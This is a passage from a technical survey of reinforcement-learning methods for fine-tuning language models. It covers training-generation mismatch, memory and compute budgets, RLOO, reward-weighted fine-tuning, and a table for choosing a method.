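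In routing replay, the training software for an MoE model reuses a recorded choice of experts. Zheng, Lin and colleagues tested this in experiments that used hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. With two or more updates per batch, training needed both routing replay and clipping to remain stable. Replaying the choices that the training software had made with the old weights worked better at two updates, but replaying the generation software's choices worked better at four and eight. With one update per batch, replay brought no benefit, probably because forcing the choice of experts also changes the policy being trained.

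### When corrections only delay the collapse

In *Beyond Precision* (February 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues question whether reweighting is enough. Their run with Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed at around step 300, just as the mismatch rose sharply. They tried several token-level and response-level corrections. Most only delayed the collapse, and some of those runs ended up worse than the uncorrected one. Only token-level truncation prevented the collapse.

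They then cut the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷, and the mismatch stayed low. Rounding errors alone shouldn't depend on the learning rate, so they suspect that large, noisy updates move the model to places where small numerical differences have bigger effects. Such a low rate slows early training, so their method starts at the normal rate and halves it repeatedly, down to a tenth of its starting value.

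They set the interval between halvings according to response length. In both models they tested, the average length jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 at around step 100, long before the collapse. The interval is about 1.8 times the step at which this jump happens. They also prove that the gradient error from mismatch is at most proportional to the square of the response length, so tripling the length raises the upper bound ninefold. The schedule stabilized both models and improved their best accuracy, but two models from the same family are little evidence for the factor of 1.8.

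These results are compatible with the finding by Zhang, Kim and colleagues that GRPO works almost as well without weighting tokens by their ratios. That experiment removed the weighting for the policy's own movement, which is small with only two updates per batch. The mismatch ratio is separate and doesn't shrink when developers make fewer updates. When Zheng, Lin and colleagues removed it, training quickly collapsed, even though they made one update per batch and the update ratio was therefore exactly 1. Their setup was also a hard test, because they used an MoE model, generated text in 8-bit precision and trained in 16-bit.

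With few updates per batch, the update ratio is mainly useful for deciding which tokens to clip. Developers can decide whether to include the mismatch ratio by measuring how much the two programs' probabilities differ. A small model without experts that uses 16-bit numbers throughout may not need it for a few hundred steps. For a long run with a large MoE model or quantized generation, token-level truncation is the safer default because it was part of the corrections that worked in the VeXact experiments and in *Beyond Precision*.

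### Diagnosing an unstable run

1. Before the first update on a batch, compare the saved probabilities with those from the training software. Log the average and the largest gap in log-probability, and the share of tokens with a mismatch ratio above 2. If most tokens differ noticeably, the likely cause is a mistake, such as a different temperature or an outdated copy of the weights. A few large gaps among thousands of tiny ones suggest rounding or, in an MoE model, different experts.
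2. Record which version of the model wrote each token. Without this, nobody can tell an old response from a mismatched one.
3. Log the mismatch ratio and the update ratio separately. The KL divergence from π_old can miss the problem if the training software recomputes the old probabilities. In the VeXact experiments, it barely changed over the first 700 steps while the reward was already falling.
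4. Repeat part of the run with one update per batch and no delay. If it still becomes unstable, old responses aren't the main cause. Mismatch, the learning rate and the reward are the next things to check.
5. If mismatch is the suspect, cap the mismatch ratio for individual tokens, then try dropping the worst responses. Count how much data each rule removes, because an overly strict one can do more damage than the mismatch.
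6. Watch for sudden growth in response length and for a gradient that gets larger while the reward levels off. If either appears, go back to an earlier checkpoint and lower the learning rate before the mismatch starts to climb.
7. Measure accuracy with the software that will serve the model. An improvement that exists only in the training software is of no use to anyone.

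## Costs, and methods that avoid them

Token-level training takes resources to measure old probabilities, and so do critics, Q heads, fresh responses and labels. A developer who can do without one of these may be able to use a method that needs far fewer resources.

### A memory budget for a 7-billion-parameter model

In a common setup, a network in training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for the Adam optimizer's more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. A frozen network takes 2 bytes per parameter. At 7 billion parameters, each trained network therefore needs about 112 GB and each frozen one about 14 GB.

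PPO typically loads four networks, as Ahmadian and colleagues point out. If all four are the same size, the budget looks like this:

| Method | Trained | Frozen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, critic | Reference model, reward model | 252 GB |
| GRPO or RLOO | Policy | Reference model, reward model | 140 GB |
| Q-SFT, second stage | Policy | Model of the sampling policy, target network | 140 GB |
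| DPO | Policy | Reference model | 126 GB |
| Weighted supervised fine-tuning | Policy | None | 112 GB |

PPO would need at least four 80 GB GPUs, and every other method in the table would need at least two. The last row assumes the data already have scores. GRPO also drops to 112 GB if the developer replaces the reward model with an automatic check and leaves out the KL penalty.

A Q head that outputs a value for every token in the vocabulary needs much less memory than a separate critic. If the model represents each position with 4,096 numbers and has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a two-layer head of the same width has 4,096 × 4,096 + 4,096 × 128,000 parameters, or about 0.54 billion. ILQL's two Q heads and their slowly updated copies would then take about 20 GB. PPO's critic outputs only one number per position, but it usually has a full-size network to itself. KLQ avoids nearly all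 of that extra memory by putting its value head on the policy's own network.

The budget leaves out activations, the intermediate results that training stores to compute gradients. They grow with the batch size and the length of the responses. For eight 1,000-token responses, the output scores alone take 4 GB, with 4 bytes stored for every vocabulary entry at each token.

It also leaves out the memory needed for generation. The software caches numbers for every token it has processed so that it doesn't have to recompute them. For a model with 32 layers that caches two sets of 4,096 numbers per layer, this takes about 0.5 MB per token, so 64 responses of 2,000 tokens each need 67 GB. The generation software often keeps its own copy of the weights, which takes another 14 GB.

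### Time and hardware

Running a 7-billion-parameter model forward takes about 14 billion arithmetic operations per token. Training on a token takes about 42 billion, because it also requires computing gradients. The table gives the totals, in billions of operations per response token, for one training pass over each response.

| Step | PPO | GRPO | RLOO | Weighted fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
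| Generate the response | 14 | 14 | 14 | – |
| Recompute old probabilities | 14 | 14 | – | – |
| Compute reference probabilities | 14 | 14 | 14 | – |
| Run the reward model | 14 | 14 | 14 | – |
| Run the critic | 14 | – | – | – |
| Train the policy | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Train the critic | 42 | – | – | – |
| Total | 154 | 98 | 84 | 42 |

The method needs a pass to compute old probabilities only because it uses ratios. LGPO saves about 15% of the training time by skipping it. For 128 responses of 32,000 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model, Zhang and colleagues estimate that this pass requires about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would take a single H100 GPU roughly 17 minutes at 40% of its peak speed. Saving the probabilities during generation adds almost no computation, but then the developer has to deal with the mismatch between the generation and training programs.

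Generation takes much longer than these counts would suggest. A model generates one token at a time, and for each token the GPU must read all 14 GB of weights, which takes an H100 about 4 milliseconds. Generating several dozen responses in parallel takes only slightly longer than generating one.

Ivison and colleagues found that generation took more than 95% of PPO's training time. Their 13-billion-parameter PPO run took three days, plus about ten hours for the reward model, while DPO took nine hours. PPO needs only twice as much memory as DPO, so the difference in memory understates the difference in training time. Across five datasets, PPO's average benchmark score was 0.7 points higher than DPO's.

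They also tried generating 512 responses at a time instead of 64. Training time fell from 60 hours to 12, and the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. At first this change severely destabilized training, because the old probabilities and the critic's forecasts came from slightly outdated models. Recomputing both just before each update fixed the problem. (It also set every importance ratio to 1, so the clipping no longer did anything.)

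A critic can use more hardware than its training memory alone requires. Venkatraman and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter critics, which need 64 GB by the rule of 16 bytes per parameter, but the two extra machines in each run had over 2,200 GB. One machine trained the critic while the other ran a copy of it to compute advantages, so that the policy never had to wait. The software can do both jobs on one machine, but then each job delays the other.

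When a group average replaces the critic, training has to wait for the slowest response in each group. Sampling continuations, as VinePPO does, can take far more compute than using a critic or a group average, since it can generate about 50 extra tokens for every token of a 500-token response.

### The cost of labels

Human labels for individual tokens would cost more than any of this. One dataset used by Ahmadian and colleagues contains 112,000 comparisons of dialogue responses. If a response has about 60 tokens, as RLOO's did in their experiments, judging every token in both responses takes about 120 judgments per pair instead of one, or about 13 million in total. Only methods that require human token-level rewards need these labels. RED, RTO and Q-RM derive token-level signals from comparisons of whole responses.

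A labeling budget may be better spent on more careful judgments of whole responses. Ivison and colleagues trained DPO models on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rates each response. The benchmark average was 61.0 when preferences were based on the mean of separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, and 60.3 when they were based on a single overall rating. HelpSteer, which also has separate ratings, did about as well with 9,270 comparisons as an older dataset with 158,530, though the two differ in other ways.

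### RLOO: one action per response

RLOO drops the critic, the importance ratios and the clipping. It treats the whole response as one action, with the KL penalty included in its reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

For each prompt, the current policy writes k responses. The gradient estimate is

(1/k) Σ_i [ R_i − (average of the other k − 1 rewards) ] ∇ log π_θ(y_i | x).

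If two responses have rewards of 10 and 9, the better one gets a weight of +1 and the other gets −1. Every token in a response gets that response's weight. The software doesn't need old probabilities, because it makes one update and then generates new responses.

More responses per prompt make the baseline more accurate, but with diminishing returns. For a prompt with a 50% success rate, the baseline's standard error is 0.5 with two responses, 0.29 with four, 0.19 with eight and 0.13 with sixteen. If the number of responses per batch is fixed, doubling the responses per prompt halves the number of prompts.

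Ahmadian and colleagues tested RLOO on summarizing Reddit posts and on helpful and harmless dialogue. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to one from the dataset.

| Method | Responses per prompt | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Policy gradient with a critic, λ = 1 | 1 | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
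| REINFORCE | 1 | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| DPO | – | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |
| RAFT | 4 | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| RLOO | 2 | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO | 4 | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

REINFORCE here means the same whole-response update with the average of past rewards as the baseline. RAFT fine-tunes the model on the best of its own k responses and discards the rest. RLOO with two responses did about as well as RAFT with four, and it was less affected by noise added to the rewards. This makes sense, since noise can easily change which response gets the highest reward.

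The most informative rows are REINFORCE and the policy gradient with a critic. Neither uses clipping, and both use the observed reward instead of bootstrapping. The critic gives every token its own baseline, but its 112 GB brought no benefit in these tests, which used short responses with one score each.

RLOO's lead over PPO is less convincing. In the Llama dialogue test, PPO's responses averaged only 16 tokens, compared with about 60 for RLOO and 104 for DPO, which suggests the PPO run had gone wrong. Ivison and colleagues later found that PPO beat DPO on all five of their datasets, but in this table PPO loses to DPO by 30 points on Llama.

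### λ and clipping, then and now

Ahmadian and colleagues also varied PPO's λ. The reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily as λ was lowered to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. They argued that a fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so the gradient is not very noisy and reducing the noise is not worth the added bias.

Later work shows that this depends on the critic and on how finely one searches over λ. Manvi and colleagues got their best results at λ = 0 with a critic that could read other responses to the same problem. Venkatraman and colleagues compared λ = 1 with λ = 0.999888 on puzzles with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. They chose the lower value so that the final reward would keep 40% of its weight at the first token. The lower value clearly improved results with both an ordinary critic and one with access to the answer, but they tested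 only one task, with two runs per setting.

For a 60-token response, a λ of about 0.985 keeps 40%, while 0.95 keeps only 5%. Ahmadian and colleagues tested no values between 0.95 and 1, so they may have missed the useful range entirely.

Their finding that clipping hardly matters has held up only in some settings. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, GRPO needed clipping to stay stable, but Dr. GRPO did not, at least for 300 steps. Like Dr. GRPO, RLOO doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, and it also has a KL penalty, which may be why it works without clipping. Training runs for reasoning models often omit this penalty, and a developer who uses RLOO without it loses a safeguard.

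### Reward-weighted fine-tuning

RLOO still needs fresh responses. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, a later version of their paper on clarifying questions, remove that requirement too. Their method, ReFit, maximizes the average of

r(x, y) log π_θ(y | x)

over a fixed set of scored responses. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that each response counts in proportion to its score.

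The justification starts from the importance-weighted form of the expected score J(θ). With u = π_θ(y | x) / π_old(y | x),

J(θ) = E under π_old of u × r(x, y).

For any positive u, u ≥ 1 + log u. At u = 1, both sides equal 1 and have a slope of 1, so the straight line u is the tangent to the curve 1 + log u at that point. The curve bends downwards everywhere, so it never rises above the line. If no score is negative, multiplying by r keeps the inequality, so

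J(θ) ≥ E under π_old of r(x, y) log π_θ(y | x) + C,

C = E under π_old of r(x, y) (1 − log π_old(y | x)).

The old probabilities now appear only in C, which doesn't depend on θ and so has no effect on the gradient. The method can therefore use logged data from an unknown source. In a conversation, the user's replies add further terms, but these don't depend on θ either.

The two sides of the bound are equal only if u = 1 for every response with a positive score, which in general means that the policy is still the sampling policy. Their gradients are also equal at that point, so the first update is an ordinary policy-gradient step. If the averages are exact, any policy that raises the bound above its starting value must have a higher expected score than the sampling policy. Averages computed from a small dataset are not exact, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

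Away from the sampling policy, the bound loosens quickly. Take the red-and-blue policy that starts with red 90% of the time. Its expected score is 0.74, but the bound gives

0.4 × (1 + log 1.8) + 0.1 × (1 + log 0.2) = 0.57.

The gap between u and 1 + log u is very large for long responses. For the earlier 1,000-token response with a ratio of 1.01 at every token, u is about 21,000 but 1 + log u is only about 11. Using 1 + log u also makes the method stable, because its gradient is the off-policy gradient with u replaced by 1, so no single response can dominate a batch. However, the method never corrects for how far the policy has moved.

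### Why scores of 9 and 10 look alike

If the model can represent any policy, the bound is highest at

π(y | x) ∝ π_old(y | x) × r(x, y).

This works well when the scores are 0 and 1. The method gives failures no weight and trains the policy to imitate successes. The red-and-blue policy ends up writing "red red" 80% of the time and "blue red" 20% of the time, which gives it a perfect score.

Suppose the sampling policy writes two responses equally often, and they score 9 and 10. The best policy would always write the better one. Under reward-weighted fine-tuning, the target probabilities are instead 9/19 and 10/19, or 47% and 53%, which raises the expected score from 9.5 to 9.53. Repeating the process with fresh data would multiply the odds of the better response by 10/9 each round, so it would take 28 rounds to reach 95%. Dividing both scores by 10 would not change the target probabilities,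 because they depend only on the ratio of the scores.

Mukherjee and colleagues' second method, SWiFt, standardizes the scores for each prompt, much as GRPO does. The scores of 9 and 10 become −0.71 and +0.71, so training now makes the first response less likely and the second more likely.

But the bound requires scores of at least 0. Multiplying u ≥ 1 + log u by a negative number reverses the inequality, so when scores have both signs, the sum is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the expected score. The objective also has no upper limit. Suppose a response with a score of −0.71 becomes a thousand times less likely. Its term in the importance-weighted objective rises from −0.71 to almost 0, which is the limit. Its term in SWiFt's objective (with the constant included) rises to +4.2 and keeps growing as the response becomes less likely. Training can therefore keep raising the objective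 by making a response less likely even after the policy has almost stopped producing it. Qi and colleagues found that a few updates of this kind can ruin a training run, and SWiFt has no clipping to prevent them.

A compromise is to weight old responses by r − V, where V is an adjustable baseline. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) studies this weighting. ReFit is the case V = 0, and setting V to the average score gives SWiFt without the division. Any V up to the lowest score keeps the weights non-negative, which preserves the bound. With V = 8.5, the weights become 0.5 and 1.5, and the target for the better response rises from 53% to 75%.

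### What the experiments show

Mukherjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on three-turn conversations about 500 tasks from each of six datasets. A scripted user asked the model to solve the problem, then to think harder, then to give a final answer. The model attempted each task three times, and the reward was GPT-4o's overall rating of the conversation. The table shows accuracy in percent for the version in which the model wrote out its reasoning. STaR-GATE fine-tunes on the highest-scoring conversations.

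| Method | ARC | MMLU | OpenBookQA | SciQA | CoSQL | MathDial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.7 | 27.7 | 36.3 | 49.6 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| DPO | 64.7 | 63.9 | 62.0 | 79.2 | 51.7 | 14.7 |
| STaR-GATE | 69.9 | 60.0 | 65.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 | 4.7 |
| ReFit | 78.9 | 71.0 | 65.0 | 91.6 | 65.0 | 8.7 |
| SWiFt | 79.9 | 70.3 | 68.1 | 92.5 | 65.0 | 19.3 |

SWiFt, counting a second version without written reasoning, had the highest accuracy in 7 of 12 experiments. It usually did only slightly better than ReFit. Mukherjee and colleagues think the difference is small because the optimizer already adapts to the scale of the gradient. The standard errors after training are mostly between 2 and 5 points, so many of the smaller gaps could be noise.

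On MMLU, CoSQL and MathDial, GPT-4o gave the untrained model a higher overall rating than SWiFt, even though that rating was the reward SWiFt trained on. The difference was clearest on CoSQL, where the untrained model scored 5.65 out of 10 and SWiFt scored 4.87. GPT-4o also rated the untrained model's MMLU answers as slightly more accurate than SWiFt's, although the automatic check marked only 27.7% of the untrained model's answers correct. Probably the untrained model often gave the right answer in a format the check didn't recognize, and training taught it the expected format. Comparisons between the trained models are therefore more informative than the large accuracy gains over the untrained one.

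None of the experiments includes PPO, GRPO or Q-SFT, so they don't show whether dropping ratios lowers accuracy. This version's written comparison is also narrower than the earlier one's. Mukherjee and colleagues say that PPO's advantage requires a token-level reward model, but they now say that GRPO uses standardized rewards and differs from their method mainly in its use of ratios.

Other evidence suggests that weighting by reward often adds little to plain fine-tuning. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) compares how different methods change a model's weights. A reward-weighted method moved the weights in nearly the same direction as supervised fine-tuning, and the total distance differed by at most 7%. The paper suggests that ordinary fine-tuning should close any gap if run for longer or with a higher learning rate. GRPO on the same fixed responses moved the weights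 in a noticeably different direction from fine-tuning. GRPO on fresh responses moved them almost at right angles to it, but this result comes from a single run.

DFT, the method in *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), weights tokens without using rewards. It multiplies each token's fine-tuning loss by the model's own probability for that token, so unlikely tokens have less influence. Trained on responses that had passed a filter for correctness, DFT scored 25.2% on Minerva Math, a set of math problems, compared with 18.9% for GRPO and 15.4% for PPO. Well-tuned online training is unlikely to trail DFT by this much in general, and the paper's claim covers only certain amounts of training data. Still, DFT takes little enough compute to be worth running as a baseline.

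### Choosing a method

Whether the developer can generate and score fresh responses matters most. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) isolates the effect of fresh data by applying DPO both to a fixed dataset and to new responses ranked by a reward model. The fresh responses gave better results, even though the reward model learned from that same dataset and the researchers tuned the offline version extensively.

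Some methods fall in between. Generating complete conversations for every update takes a lot of compute, so *DRIFT* separates generation from training in multi-turn tasks and uses importance-weighted fine-tuning. For data from a much older policy, Zhang and colleagues recommend methods that rely on a KL penalty instead of probability ratios.

The table gives a reasonable first choice for each situation. "Short" means up to a few hundred tokens. The rows for logged data are based mostly on results from small models, so a developer should compare any of those choices with fine-tuning on the best responses.

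| Responses | Old probabilities | Length | Scores | Try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Not needed | Short | One | RLOO with a KL penalty | No critic, ratios or clipping |
| Fresh | Saved or recomputed | Long | One | GRPO with clipping | Allows several updates per batch |
| Fresh | Too costly to obtain | Long | One | LGPO | Limits updates without old probabilities |
| Fresh, but slow to generate | Saved or recomputed | Long | One | PPO with a pretrained critic and λ close to 1 | Needs only one response per prompt |
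| Fresh | Saved or recomputed | Either | Each step | PPO or GRPO with step rewards | Feedback arrives earlier |
| Logged by a recent version of the model | Known | Either | One | MinPRO | Tolerates some delay |
| Logged | Unknown | Short | One | Reward-weighted fine-tuning, minus the lowest score | Lowest cost, and keeps the bound |
| Logged | Unknown | Either | Comparisons only | DPO | Needs no separate reward model |
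| Logged | Unknown | Short | Each step | ILQL | Can combine good steps from different responses |
| Logged | Unknown | Long | Each step | ShiQ | Avoids long chains of one-step targets |
| Logged | Unknown | Long | One | Fine-tuning on the best responses, then fresh data if possible | A log covers few of the possible long responses |
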